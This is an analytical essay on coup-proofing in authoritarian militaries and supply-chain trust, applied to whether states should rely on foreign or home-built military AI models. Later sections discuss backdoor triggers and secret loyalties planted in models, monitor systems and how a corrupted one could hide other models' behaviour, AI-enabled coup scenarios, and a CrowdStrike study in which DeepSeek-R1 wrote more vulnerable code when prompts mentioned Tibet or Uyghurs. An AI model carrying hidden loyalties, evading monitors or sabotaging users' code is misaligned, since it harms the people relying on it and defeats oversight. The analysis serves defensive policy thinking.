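Coup-proofing weakened Syria's army in its 1973 war with Israel. Egypt and Syria had each just received several hundred new T-62 tanks. Egypt put its tanks in the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the attack. Syria gave its own to units that protected the regime or waited in reserve, so the divisions that made its first assault lacked the best equipment. Iraq had trouble coordinating its forces. Its chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard, the country's parallel army,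 had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, attributes the uneven record of authoritarian armies to how they handle promotions, training, command and information. Rulers who fear a coup may restrict exercises, make units wait for orders from the top and prevent commanders from sharing information. These restrictions make a plot harder to organise, but they also leave the army with units that have never practised together and can't react quickly to an enemy. Rulers can also use fuel as a means of control. Quinlivan reports that the Saudi air force commonly limited it on training flights, which restricted how far the aircraft could go.

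Quinlivan and Talmadge disagree about whether these regimes encourage technical skill. Quinlivan thinks they do, partly because a skilled officer understands how risky a coup would be. Such an officer would also want detailed plans and more units, which would give the security services more chances to discover him. Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups often hold back military expertise because they find it threatening.

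Some rulers put watchers inside the army. Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, studies political officers, loyalists whom a regime commissions into its forces to watch for disloyalty. Iraq's Military Security Service had 5,000 members, enough to place agents at every level. An officer who knows someone is reporting on him has a reason to avoid bold decisions. The watchers can also threaten the ruler. In 1973 the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party nearly overthrew the government, partly because he had no rival. Iraq then created several agencies with overlapping duties.

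### What the measures cost in war

In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) compared coup-proofing with battlefield outcomes. They argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units. They concluded that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it fought. Two armies with equally suspicious rulers may therefore be evenly matched, but either would be at a disadvantage against an enemy that trusts its officers.

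Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, studied the outcomes of whole wars. States that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a significant role inside the country, appeared substantially less likely to win, even after the researchers controlled for type of government and material strength.

Narang and Talmadge also improved on a common measure, whether a country had recently had a coup. That measure did not distinguish the United States from Iraq when they fought in 1991, because neither had had a recent coup. But American officers accepted a strong norm against intervening in politics, while Saddam had purged anyone who might have been able to replace him.

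These findings are correlations, and governments that fear coups may lose wars because of other weaknesses. It is also unclear how well coup-proofing protects rulers. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer but leaves the general risk of a coup high. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) responds to research that found no evidence that dividing an army into rival organisations prevents coups.

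### Iraq in the war with Iran

Iraq is a useful comparison because it changed its approach during a single war. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) argues that the Iraqi army became quite effective in the later years of the 1980–88 war with Iran because Saddam's view of the threats he faced had changed. He changed his policies on promotions, training, command and information, the four practices she later used to compare authoritarian armies.

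The Republican Guard shows part of this change. According to Quinlivan, it grew from little more than a brigade at the start of the war to about seven brigades by 1986. In March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and senior officials to discuss whether their defensive strategy would lead to defeat. The Guard then grew to 28 brigades, far too many for Saddam to fill from his inner circle. He transferred competent officers and soldiers into it from other units and drafted college students. In the last offensives of the war, the Guard fought alongside the regular army in large formations.

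The comparison holds the country and its ruler constant, which studies of many countries can't do. It doesn't isolate the effect of the new policies, because Iraq also decided at the 1987 meeting to increase its gas attacks and its attacks on tankers, and Iran had been fighting for years. But it suggests that a ruler can relax some controls when he fears defeat more than he fears his officers.

### Why an insecure ruler may want a less able agent

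In their 2011 paper *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proposed a reason why dictators appoint less competent advisers. In their model, an able adviser is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, and therefore when he would gain from betrayal.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. An enemy offers a ruler's adviser a bribe to join a plot. The adviser gains 10 units if he joins and the plot succeeds, loses 20 if he joins and it fails, and gets nothing if he stays loyal. Suppose the ruler is weak and half of all plots would succeed. An adviser who can't tell which plots will succeed would lose 5 units on average by joining, so he stays loyal. An able adviser can tell, so he joins the half that will succeed. If the ruler is secure and only one plot in 50 would succeed, the able adviser betrays him only 2% of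 the time, and the ruler can employ him with little risk.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times article by a co-author of this model, calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes for him, so he puts still more weight on loyalty. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) offers a different explanation, which is that subordinates who would have poor prospects without the ruler have more reason to protect him.

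Some states avoid the choice between loyalty and skill. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* that leaders can sometimes consolidate political control while still building a powerful military. Generous pay may be one way, since it can keep soldiers loyal to a regime without reducing their training. Talmadge thinks strong institutions and peaceful relations with the army remove much of the need for harmful controls. In another text, Reiter argues that elected leaders have better information about whether they would win a war, partly because a free press allows open debate.

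*When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) finds that coup risk falls during prolonged wars between states. This would help little with a nuclear deterrent, because a state has to trust its deterrent before a war begins.

### From soldiers to AI models

None of these studies is about AI, so applying them to models is an inference. Each method of controlling an army has a rough counterpart in controlling military AI.

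| Method in an army | Counterpart in military AI | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | A model built at home by vetted staff | Lower performance if foreign developers are ahead |
| Parallel forces | Competing models from separate developers | More expense and harder coordination |
| Political officers | Monitoring systems that check a model's behaviour | False alarms and slower decisions |
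| Restricted communication | Isolation from other networks and models | A less complete picture of events |
| Restricted training | Small models that can do only one task | Less help in unexpected situations |

A system that checks every other model is an attractive target, because whoever corrupts it can hide what all the others do. Iraq faced a similar problem in 1973 and responded by having agencies watch one another and report separately to the leadership. A state could do the same with monitors from different developers, as long as each could warn commanders without going through the others.

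The problem with Syria's tanks could also recur with AI. A state might keep its most trusted model on an isolated network that serves its nuclear forces and leave conventional units with a weaker one. That would protect its ability to retaliate, but it would also make its conventional forces more likely to fail, which the Defense Science Board feared could lead to an early decision about using nuclear weapons.

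Loyalty tests may do the most harm when leaders apply them to the people who build a model. Engineers chosen mainly for personal loyalty might be worse at filtering training data or investigating suspicious results. Although they would be less likely to work for a rival, they would be more likely to miss a trigger the rival had planted.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Coup plotters have to recruit people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. Quinlivan notes that the more messages conspirators exchange, the more likely the security services are to uncover them. An attacker who plants a trigger in a model doesn't need to recruit each copy, and no copy will report the others. Two armies with different commanders are at least separate groups of people, but having one model monitor another achieves little if both come from the same compromised base model.

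Unlike a ruler dealing with a general, a model's owner can copy the model, run it through thousands of simulated crises, examine its internal workings and retrain it. But those tests may never include the input that triggers a backdoor. The ruler also has evidence about a general that nobody has about a model, such as his family ties and what he did during the last attempted coup.

Rulers use soldiers' grievances and ambitions to keep them loyal, paying some well and promoting others quickly. Quinlivan adds that members of Iraq's security services had taken part in so many abuses that they could not expect to survive a change of government. Pay and fear have no effect on a planted trigger, so a state can't use them to make a backdoored model safer.

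Egorov and Sonin's argument applies less well to a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which doesn't weigh the risks of betrayal as an adviser does. The argument would fit better if a model had a secret loyalty that it could pursue flexibly. A more capable model might then be better at recognising when it could help whoever it secretly served without being detected, which would give its owner a reason to prefer a less capable one. Researchers have so far built only narrow versions of such loyalties.

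The causes of weakness also differ. In Talmadge's account, a ruler deliberately reduces an army's skill because that skill makes the army threatening. Getting better at tracking missiles does not make a model more loyal to a foreign state. A state that builds its own model loses performance only if its developers are behind, so it can't use the battlefield studies to estimate that loss.

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can be disloyal without staging a coup, by declining to defend the ruler against a popular uprising or rebellion. This may be the closest parallel to a deterrent with a planted trigger, which would fail its owner in much the same way.

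### When the hidden principal is at home

*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who have weakened their armies through coup-proofing try to compensate by forming alliances and by pursuing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such a leader might also be tempted to use AI to replace officers he distrusts. He and the rest of the country would then have to worry about whom the AI served.

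People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials.

Some researchers describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly demand military systems that obey him personally. The leader of an AI company, or another insider, could hide a loyalty in models that the armed forces later adopt. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons. These scenarios depend on AI that outperforms leading human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking. They are forecasts and are not based on an actual AI-enabled coup.

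A foreign rival might want the deterrent to fail during a war, which mainly threatens the "always" half of the American always/never rule. An insider planning to rule the country would probably want the deterrent to keep working, because he would need it himself, but he might want to control who could give it orders, which threatens the "never" half.

An insider would also be harder to keep out, because he might already have legitimate access to the training data and the authority to approve changes. Building the model at home could exclude a foreign developer but still leave the insider in place. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several institutions oversight of the most capable ones. Shared oversight differs from most of the methods Quinlivan describes, which protect the ruler but don't protect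 the country from him.

Saddam had to open the Republican Guard to outsiders because his inner circle could not fill 28 brigades. A shortage of loyal people would constrain a leader much less in an automated force. A small team of loyal engineers could supply the same model to every unit, so a leader who relied on that model would need other people's consent less.

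## What did trusted chip factories, telecom bans and home production achieve?

Long before military AI, states depended on foreign equipment they couldn't fully inspect. The United States accredited factories to make chips for its weapons. Britain inspected Huawei's telecom equipment for years and then banned it from 5G networks. China, Russia and India set out to replace foreign hardware and software with their own. These programmes have cost many billions of dollars, although hardly anyone has publicly proved that a supplier sabotaged its products.

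### The Trusted Foundry programme

The Pentagon worried that a worker in a foreign factory could add a hidden circuit to a chip meant for an American weapon, so in 2004 it started the Trusted Foundry programme with the National Security Agency. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and IBM was the only American one able to make the advanced chips the military wanted. Officials establish trust by assessing the people and processes that design, make and distribute a chip, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony for the Government Accountability Office. Accredited suppliers need security clearances for their staff and buildings.

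There is little public evidence of the feared sabotage. In 2012 a Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military supply chain, but most were old or relabelled chips that dealers had passed off as new. The same year two British researchers, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods, said they had found a backdoor in an American company's chip with military uses. The company said it was a testing feature, and some outside experts agreed.

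The programme's main problem was that it relied on IBM. By August 2014 the Pentagon had accredited 63 other suppliers, but it made little use of them because they lacked IBM's technology. Mak says the strategy aimed to keep out malicious content and protect secrets, and did not address the risk of depending on a single source. The Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon in 2005 to plan for its future chip supply.

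In 2015 IBM, which was losing money on its chip plants, paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them over. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States but owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, and American regulators approved the deal. A U.S. House committee heard that many of its members doubted the country could keep its military lead in advanced chips. Mak found no near-term alternative to the plants. The Pentagon had chosen IBM as a supplier partly because it was American, but had no way to make it stay in the business.

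The military was also too small a customer to influence what chip companies built. It buys a few chips of many kinds and needs them for decades, while commercial companies want millions of the latest kind. Engineers name chip generations by a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. In 2015 the Pentagon counted anything at 90 nanometres or below as leading-edge, although phones with 14-nanometre chips were already on sale. Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the one trusted advanced plant could make nothing newer than 32 nanometres. GlobalFoundries gave up developing its most advanced generation in 2018. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* quotes an industry and government working group that feared the lack of advanced trusted foundries could "precipitate a crisis."

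### Checking chips from factories nobody trusts

The Pentagon responded by looking for ways to use untrusted factories safely. Merritt describes programmes meant to allow any factory to make classified chips by 2019.

IARPA funded a method that divides chipmaking between two plants. An overseas plant makes the transistors, and a trusted plant adds the wiring that connects them. Without seeing the wiring, people at the overseas plant can't easily tell what the circuit does or where a hidden change would be useful. Researchers have since shown that an attacker can guess some of the missing connections, because designers tend to place connected parts close together.

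Inspectors can also take a finished chip apart, photograph it under an electron microscope and compare it with the design. Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One group made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, and another group had to find where the files no longer matched the hardware. It found 37 of the changes, and the three it missed were all in the newest chip, which was made on a 28-nanometre process.

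Taking a chip apart to inspect it destroys it, so inspectors can only check a sample. If the factory altered the master pattern, every chip in the batch will have the same flaw, so a sample is enough. But if the factory tampered with only 1% of the chips, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99^100).

Verification has not replaced trusted factories. The Pentagon signed a third ten-year contract, worth up to $3.1 billion, with its trusted foundry, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. In 2024 the US government also promised Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for the military at home.

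The programme probably made tampering harder at accredited plants, but there are no public figures on how often anyone tried. It worked best for equipment that could use old technology. Sandia National Laboratories makes special chips for American nuclear warheads in its own plant in New Mexico, using methods that go back to the 1990s. Those methods are good enough because a warhead needs very little computing power, whereas a large AI model needs the advanced chips that the programme struggled most to supply.

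### Inspecting Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese company, became a major supplier to British phone and broadband networks in the 2000s. Western officials feared that the Chinese government could order it to spy on those networks or shut them down. Britain responded by inspecting the equipment at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ supervised their technical work. From 2014, an oversight board that included British officials, telecom companies and Huawei reported on the centre every year.

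In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board said Britain had sufficiently mitigated any risk from Huawei's equipment. Two years later, the board could offer "only limited assurance." The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains the reasons most clearly.

The inspectors had Huawei's source code, but they needed to know whether the software running in phone masts and exchanges came from it. They tried to check by compiling the source themselves and comparing the result with Huawei's product, but Huawei's process was too disorderly to repeat. Some of the virtual machines it used for compiling still held files from earlier jobs, and some of its tools gave different results each time. By the end of 2018 Huawei had made one product that the inspectors could reproduce,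 but no British company could use that version in its network.

The centre's 38 staff also completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, including default passwords and memory errors that an outsider might exploit. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's computer security arm, believed these were caused by poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference.

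By that conclusion, Huawei had not created these defects deliberately, but the equipment was still unsafe. Anyone who found the flaws, including China, could use them. Poor code also makes sabotage harder to detect, since a deliberate flaw among hundreds of accidental ones would look like another mistake.

No government appears to have published technical proof that Huawei planted a backdoor. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Australian intelligence had traced a 2012 breach to malicious code in a Huawei software update, but Huawei denied this.

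According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020 and supplied eight products whose software the inspectors could link to its source code. The board still saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality that year. After ten years of inspection, Britain had learned a great deal about the equipment and trusted it less than in 2016.

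### Why Britain removed the equipment

In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. The company would be kept out of the most sensitive parts and could supply up to 35% of the equipment that connects phones to masts. Six months later ministers banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove what they had already installed.

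The inspectors had not found a backdoor. In May 2020 the United States had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) explains that Huawei would have to replace many of its suppliers, and that the NCSC lacked confidence in the available alternatives. The inspectors' knowledge of the old products would be less useful for new ones built from different parts. American officials had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, so it is hard to know how much of the decision to remove it was based on technical advice.

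*UK fully bans Huawei from 5G* (Technology Decisions) reports that ministers expected the UK's 2020 decisions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT estimated its cost at £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. Vodafone's network chief said in Data Center Dynamics' *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan* that the company had to replace the older equipment at a mast before it could add 5G. Vodafone paid for both from the same budget.

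The UK government made the removal of Huawei equipment legally binding in 2022 by issuing orders to 35 companies. It postponed two of the interim deadlines because some customers might otherwise have lost service, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network* reports that BT still missed the deadline for its network core, although it had removed 99% of the equipment. By March 2026 BT had taken Huawei out of its 5G masts and most of its 4G ones, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). The public can't easily check the other companies' progress. When someone asked Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, for a list of breaches, it replied that it did not hold one and referred the question to a government department (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

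Once Huawei's equipment is gone from its 5G masts, Britain no longer has to worry that the company will use it to sabotage them. But Britain has no centre like the one for Huawei that publishes inspections of Ericsson and Nokia, the Nordic companies that replaced Huawei at BT. It trusts them more mainly because of where they come from. Huawei's equipment also remains in fixed broadband networks, where the government had feared that a quick ban would leave companies with a single supplier.

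### Section 889 and the cost of replacement

The United States never set up an inspection centre like Britain's. Section 889 of the defence act that Congress passed in 2018 bars federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of radios and cameras. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from hiring companies that use this equipment, even if the companies use it only for work unrelated to the government.

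The second part was expensive because contractors had to find out what they owned. Officials expected it to cost $11 billion in the first year and $2 billion a year after that, according to MeriTalk's *U.S. Huawei Divorce to Cost $11 Billion Up Front*.

Congress also agreed to pay phone companies, most of them small and rural, to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. It first provided about $1.9 billion, enough for only 39.5% of approved costs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, borrowed another $3.08 billion and repaid it in 2026 by auctioning radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. By June 2026 the companies had finished 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 six months earlier (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026). Many of the others have extensions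 beyond the May deadline, and the FCC (2026) required new progress reports from them by 28 September.

The European Union is considering a similar rule, and estimates of its cost vary widely. According to Mediasat's *Відмова від Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026), the European Commission's figures imply €10–13 billion over three years, while a study that European telecom companies commissioned puts the total at €30–40 billion. Mediasat attributes the gap to the Commission counting only mobile networks, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the companies' figure for mobile networks alone is €16–22 billion. Critics say the study includes equipment that the companies would have replaced anyway. A defence ministry that asks its contractors what abandoning a foreign AI model would cost can expect the same argument.

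These bans did not keep Chinese spies out of American networks. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom they linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several of the country's largest phone companies. Replacing Huawei equipment closed one route into the networks, but the hackers got in partly through known flaws in equipment from Western makers such as Cisco.

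### Home production in China, Russia and India

China had better public evidence for its fears than the Western governments that banned Huawei. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, showed that the National Security Agency intercepted network equipment being shipped to customers, hid surveillance devices in it and sent it on. The agency had also broken into Huawei's headquarters.

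In 2019 the Financial Times reported that China had told government offices to remove foreign computers and software within three years. A later order, known as Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, according to the Wall Street Journal. Under its industrial plans, China had also aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025. The research firm IC Insights estimated that it made about 17% in 2021, or less than 7% counting only Chinese-owned companies.

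Chinese companies have since made much better chips. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone that contained an advanced processor made in China, but analysts concluded that the factory had used Dutch machines to make it. Chinese software has also relied on foreign work. A Chinese military university developed an operating system called Kylin for secure government use, and in 2006 a programmer showed that much of its core closely matched FreeBSD, a free system written abroad. Later versions use Linux, which programmers around the world maintain. Chinese engineers can at least inspect the code of both FreeBSD and Linux, because it is open.

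Sanctions hindered Russia's plans to replace foreign parts in its military equipment more than sabotage did. In 2015 a deputy defence minister said the country would replace them in 826 types of equipment by 2025. In 2022 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, most of them recovered in Ukraine, and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most made by American companies.

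Russia also designed its own processors, called Elbrus and Baikal, but relied on a Taiwanese company to make the advanced versions. Taiwan stopped supplying them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A Russian design may protect against a fault planted by a foreign designer, but it can't secure supplies from a foreign factory. The state-controlled bank Sberbank also tested an Elbrus server in 2021 and found it much weaker than an Intel one and unsuitable for its needs.

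India has concentrated on weapons. It has published lists of more than 500 types of equipment that its forces should eventually buy only from domestic producers. Its Tejas fighter is an Indian design, but late deliveries of its American engines have delayed the latest version. In 2023 the defence ministry began replacing Microsoft Windows on its computers with Maya, an operating system that Indian agencies built from the open-source Ubuntu.

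Rules on where parts come from have been hard to enforce even for simple products. India barred makers of military drones from using Chinese parts, and in 2025 it cancelled orders for 400 drones from Indian companies over concern that they contained such parts. India can make a few chips entirely at home. In 2025 its space agency introduced a rocket processor made in a government plant with a 180-nanometre process, which dates from around 2000. This works because old technology is good enough for a rocket's computer, as it is for American warheads.

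None of the three governments has published evidence that its forces became harder to sabotage. Each has probably gained some protection against foreign suppliers cutting it off, particularly China. Protection against hidden faults is more doubtful, because domestic engineers still use foreign machines, parts and code.

### What carries over to AI models

Chip inspectors have a great advantage over inspectors of AI models, because they can compare photographs of a chip with its design and look for circuits the designer didn't draw. A trained model has no such design. Even for ordinary software, Britain's inspectors could give only limited assurance, although they had source code, vetted staff and a cooperative supplier.

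Chip factories are also much easier to guard than the training data and base models that go into an AI system. The Pentagon can fence a plant, require security clearances for its workers and count the chips that leave. Training text from the public web can come from any country, and a company on another continent can download an open-weight base model in a few hours, retrain it and sell the result as its own.

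A government might therefore find it harder to ban a foreign model than to ban Huawei. BT knew roughly where its Huawei equipment was because engineers had installed it on masts. A developer may have trained a domestic model on text that a foreign one wrote, or used a foreign coding assistant to build its software, without keeping a record of either. A strict ban on contractors that use foreign models would raise the same difficulty as the second part of Section 889, because every contractor would have to search its own systems and many might not know whether they use such a model.

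Removing an AI model should be quicker than removing telecom equipment, because it doesn't involve replacing hardware on masts. Britain allowed more than seven years to remove banned equipment from its 5G networks, while a military could install a different model in days. It would still need to test the new model and retrain its crews, and it might have nothing as good to switch to.

A home-built model can also depend on foreign factories. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, including those that American companies design. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says that controlling the whole AI supply chain would be a significant advantage in future conflicts, and that China has been rapidly developing its own. But poisoning a model is probably easier than sabotaging it through a rigged chip.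 A state with a limited budget that mainly fears planted triggers would therefore do better to vet the training data and the base model than to build its own chip plant.

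## When is a weaker home-built model the better choice?

Few states can build an AI model as good as the best American ones. The rest have to choose between a better foreign model and a weaker one of their own. Their choice depends on how much performance they would give up, how likely each model is to be compromised, and how much harm a compromised model could do.

### Four ways to get a model

With remote access, a military sends its questions over a network to a model on the foreign developer's computers. It gets the best performance available, but the developer can read every question, change the model, or switch it off at any time. The military can't examine the parameters, or even confirm that today's model is the one it tested last week.

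If the military downloads a foreign open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, its questions stay on those computers and nobody can alter or take back the copy. But any backdoor in the parameters comes with the download, and the developer may stop publishing new versions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint congressional report on Chinese AI, calls open-weight releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The committee was arguing for an American alternative, but a state can worry about losing future versions without accepting the committee's account of Chinese motives.

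A state can also retrain a foreign base model on its own data. This may make the model better at military tasks and weaken a backdoor trigger, but nobody has shown that it reliably removes one. The retrained model can also pass for a domestic product. For example, the company behind the American coding tool Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

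Building a model entirely at home keeps foreign developers out of the training process, but it does not keep out poisoned public text or disloyal insiders. Even China may not have built its models entirely at home. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

| Option | Planted triggers | Withdrawal of access | Leaks | Capability lost |
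|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model by remote access | The developer could add one at any time | Can be immediate | The developer can read every question | None |
| Foreign open-weight model run at home | Any trigger in the download remains | Affects only future versions | Possible if the model can reach an outside network | Roughly three to eight months of progress |
| Foreign base model retrained at home | May survive retraining, and insiders could add more | Affects only future versions | As above, and a stolen copy could reveal secrets it was trained on | Similar, though it may do better at military tasks |
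| Model built wholly at home | Could come from public data or insiders | Chip supplies could still stop | As for a retrained model | None for the leading country, often the most for others |

### How far behind would a home model be?

Open-weight models give a rough idea of what a state loses by avoiding remote access. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. In October 2026 it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

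Other tests give different results, even for the same model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses version 4.1 for every model, reports that a closed American model had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same version. Scores from other versions are not comparable.

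The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. CAISI (2026) placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about two by DeepSeek's own figures. The model scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The essay *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two, though it warns that open models may score poorly in private testing because outside companies run them badly.

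The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. It points out that CAISI sees a widening gap between the United States and China, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

National champions elsewhere probably trail the frontier by more than China's do. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. If so, the open-weight models of France's Mistral AI were weaker, and a French force that relied on them would have been further behind the frontier than the Chinese figures suggest.

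If a home-built model lags by a few months, that may not matter much to a force that changes its software slowly. If a military freezes a warning model for three years, the model will be three years old by the end, wherever it came from.

### A break-even example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign model has a military value of 1 when it works as intended, and a home-built model has a value of 0.8. The state thinks there is a 2% chance that the home-built model is compromised. Let *f* be the chance that the foreign model is compromised.

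If a compromised model is worthless but not harmful, the home model's expected value is 0.8 × 0.98, or 0.784, and the foreign model's is 1 − *f*. The foreign model is better until *f* reaches about 22%.

Now suppose a betrayal has a value of −5 units. The home model's expected value falls to 0.784 − 5 × 0.02, or 0.684. The foreign model's becomes (1 − *f*) − 5*f*, or 1 − 6*f*, which equals 0.684 when *f* is about 5%.

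The table shows the highest chance of compromise at which the foreign model is still the better choice.

| Value of the home model | Betrayal costs nothing extra | Betrayal costs 5 | Betrayal costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 10% | 2.5% |

As the harm from betrayal grows, the limit approaches 2%, the home model's chance of compromise. When that harm is 100, even a home model half as good as the foreign one is the better choice, unless the foreign one is almost as safe.

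The result depends on good security at home. If the home-built model had a 10% chance of being compromised, the limit for a betrayal with a loss of 5 would rise from about 5% to 13%, because building at home would offer less protection.

The state could also do without AI. Suppose this option has a value of 0.6 and no risk of a planted trigger. The home model is better if the loss from betrayal is 5, but if the loss is 10, the model's expected value falls to 0.584 and the state should leave AI out.

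### Why a deterrent resembles the costly case

A compromised translation model is often little worse than a useless one, because its users notice the bad translations and switch to another. The owner of a compromised deterrent may not notice the problem until an attack, when it is too late to switch.

The owner also takes risks because it trusts the deterrent. In the earlier bargaining example, a state that stood firm, unaware that its rival had disabled its forces, did far worse than if it had given way. It would have been better off knowing that it had no deterrent. If the model also leaked the positions of the state's submarines, the state could lose them as well.

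How much harm a backdoor could do depends partly on how the state designs its forces. If those forces can retaliate without the model, the state could accept a higher risk of a backdoor to get a better foreign model. It therefore makes sense to settle the force design before choosing the supplier.

This method is weak because nobody can measure *f*. A state might reasonably estimate it at anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the limit of about 5% falls in the middle of that range. The estimate also depends on the supplier. A Chinese developer might be under pressure to weaken a force that deters China. An American company has less reason to sabotage the French deterrent, but Russia might secretly try to poison the company's model.

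### What tests of DeepSeek found

Governments that worry about Chinese models can point to some test results, although none shows a deliberately planted trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, comes closest. The company's researchers ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, themselves and gave it 50 coding tasks. They tried 121 versions of a phrase saying whom the code was for and repeated each task five times.

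Without any such phrase, 19% of the model's code was vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each version of the phrase produced 250 answers, so about 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 without the phrase. Among 121 versions, one or two might differ by that much by chance, but chance doesn't easily explain why the phrases that significantly worsened the code included references to Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement. Another AI model scored the answers, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had checked.

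CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Communist Party values may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this affected its coding. If that is right, the model had a harmful trigger that nobody planted. A military would still have to guard against it, but could not treat it as evidence of sabotage.

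DeepSeek also trained a version of Llama, an American open-weight model, on R1's answers. That version showed the same biases, often more strongly. A state that trains its own model on text from a foreign one might therefore import the foreign model's flaws, even if it starts from a different base model.

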